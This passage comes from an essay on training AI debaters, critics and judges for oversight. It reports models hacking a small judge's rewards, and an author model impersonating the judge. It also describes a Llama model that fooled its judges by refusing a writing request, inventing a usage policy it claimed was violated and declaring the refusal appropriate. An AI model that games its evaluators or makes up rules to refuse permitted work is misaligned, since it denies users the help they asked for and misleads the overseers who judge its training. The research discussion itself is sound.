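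Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the author were no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that training can produce new behaviour in the author, while choosing among existing solutions cannot. For example, during training the author began to impersonate the judge in almost every solution, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to that.

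The Arcadia tests could also have missed a small benefit, because the main ones used only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected critiques more strongly. To save money, the researchers also switched off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics often raised several false objections before they found a real flaw, and by then the judge may have stopped believing them.

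The disagreement affects how easily a developer can use an independent critic. If a fixed critic is good enough, the developer can use any capable model, including one from another company. But if the critic has to learn alongside the author, using a different model for each role means training two models, which Kenton and colleagues say would double the memory required.

More elaborate rules do not necessarily solve incentive problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover–estimator debate, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's claims. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

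### Training without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues hope to extend debate training to tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research and writing. They suggest that the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, could substitute for correct answers when they measure the results.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this could go wrong. They used a large OpenAI model as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained other models on the smaller judges' verdicts, without critics. When the small judge gave a score without reasoning first, the models earned rising rewards from it while their scores from the large model fell, which revealed that they were hacking the small judge.

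When the small judge reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores rose as well. But one of the trained models, a small Llama, had learned to fool both judges. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request violated, and declared its refusal appropriate. This also worked on a third judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time. A developer relying on the stronger judge would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

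A critic might have exposed this by pointing out that no such policy existed. A judge with access to the real policy could have checked that objection, even though there is no answer key for a good story. The mathematics results seem most likely to carry over to tasks like this, where the judge can check individual objections although nobody can mark the whole answer. When the task is to summarize a long report, for example, the critic can quote a passage that the summary contradicts. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps when the critic judges answers better than the judge does. They similarly recommend rewarding critics for checks that could prove them wrong, rather than for disagreement in general.

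The school lottery debate has no such check on which policy is fairer. A critic trained on 1 − r would learn which complaints persuade the judge, and the author would learn which policy she dislikes least. If she cared most about short journeys, the author would learn to recommend allocating places by distance, and its reward would rise whether or not that policy was fairer.
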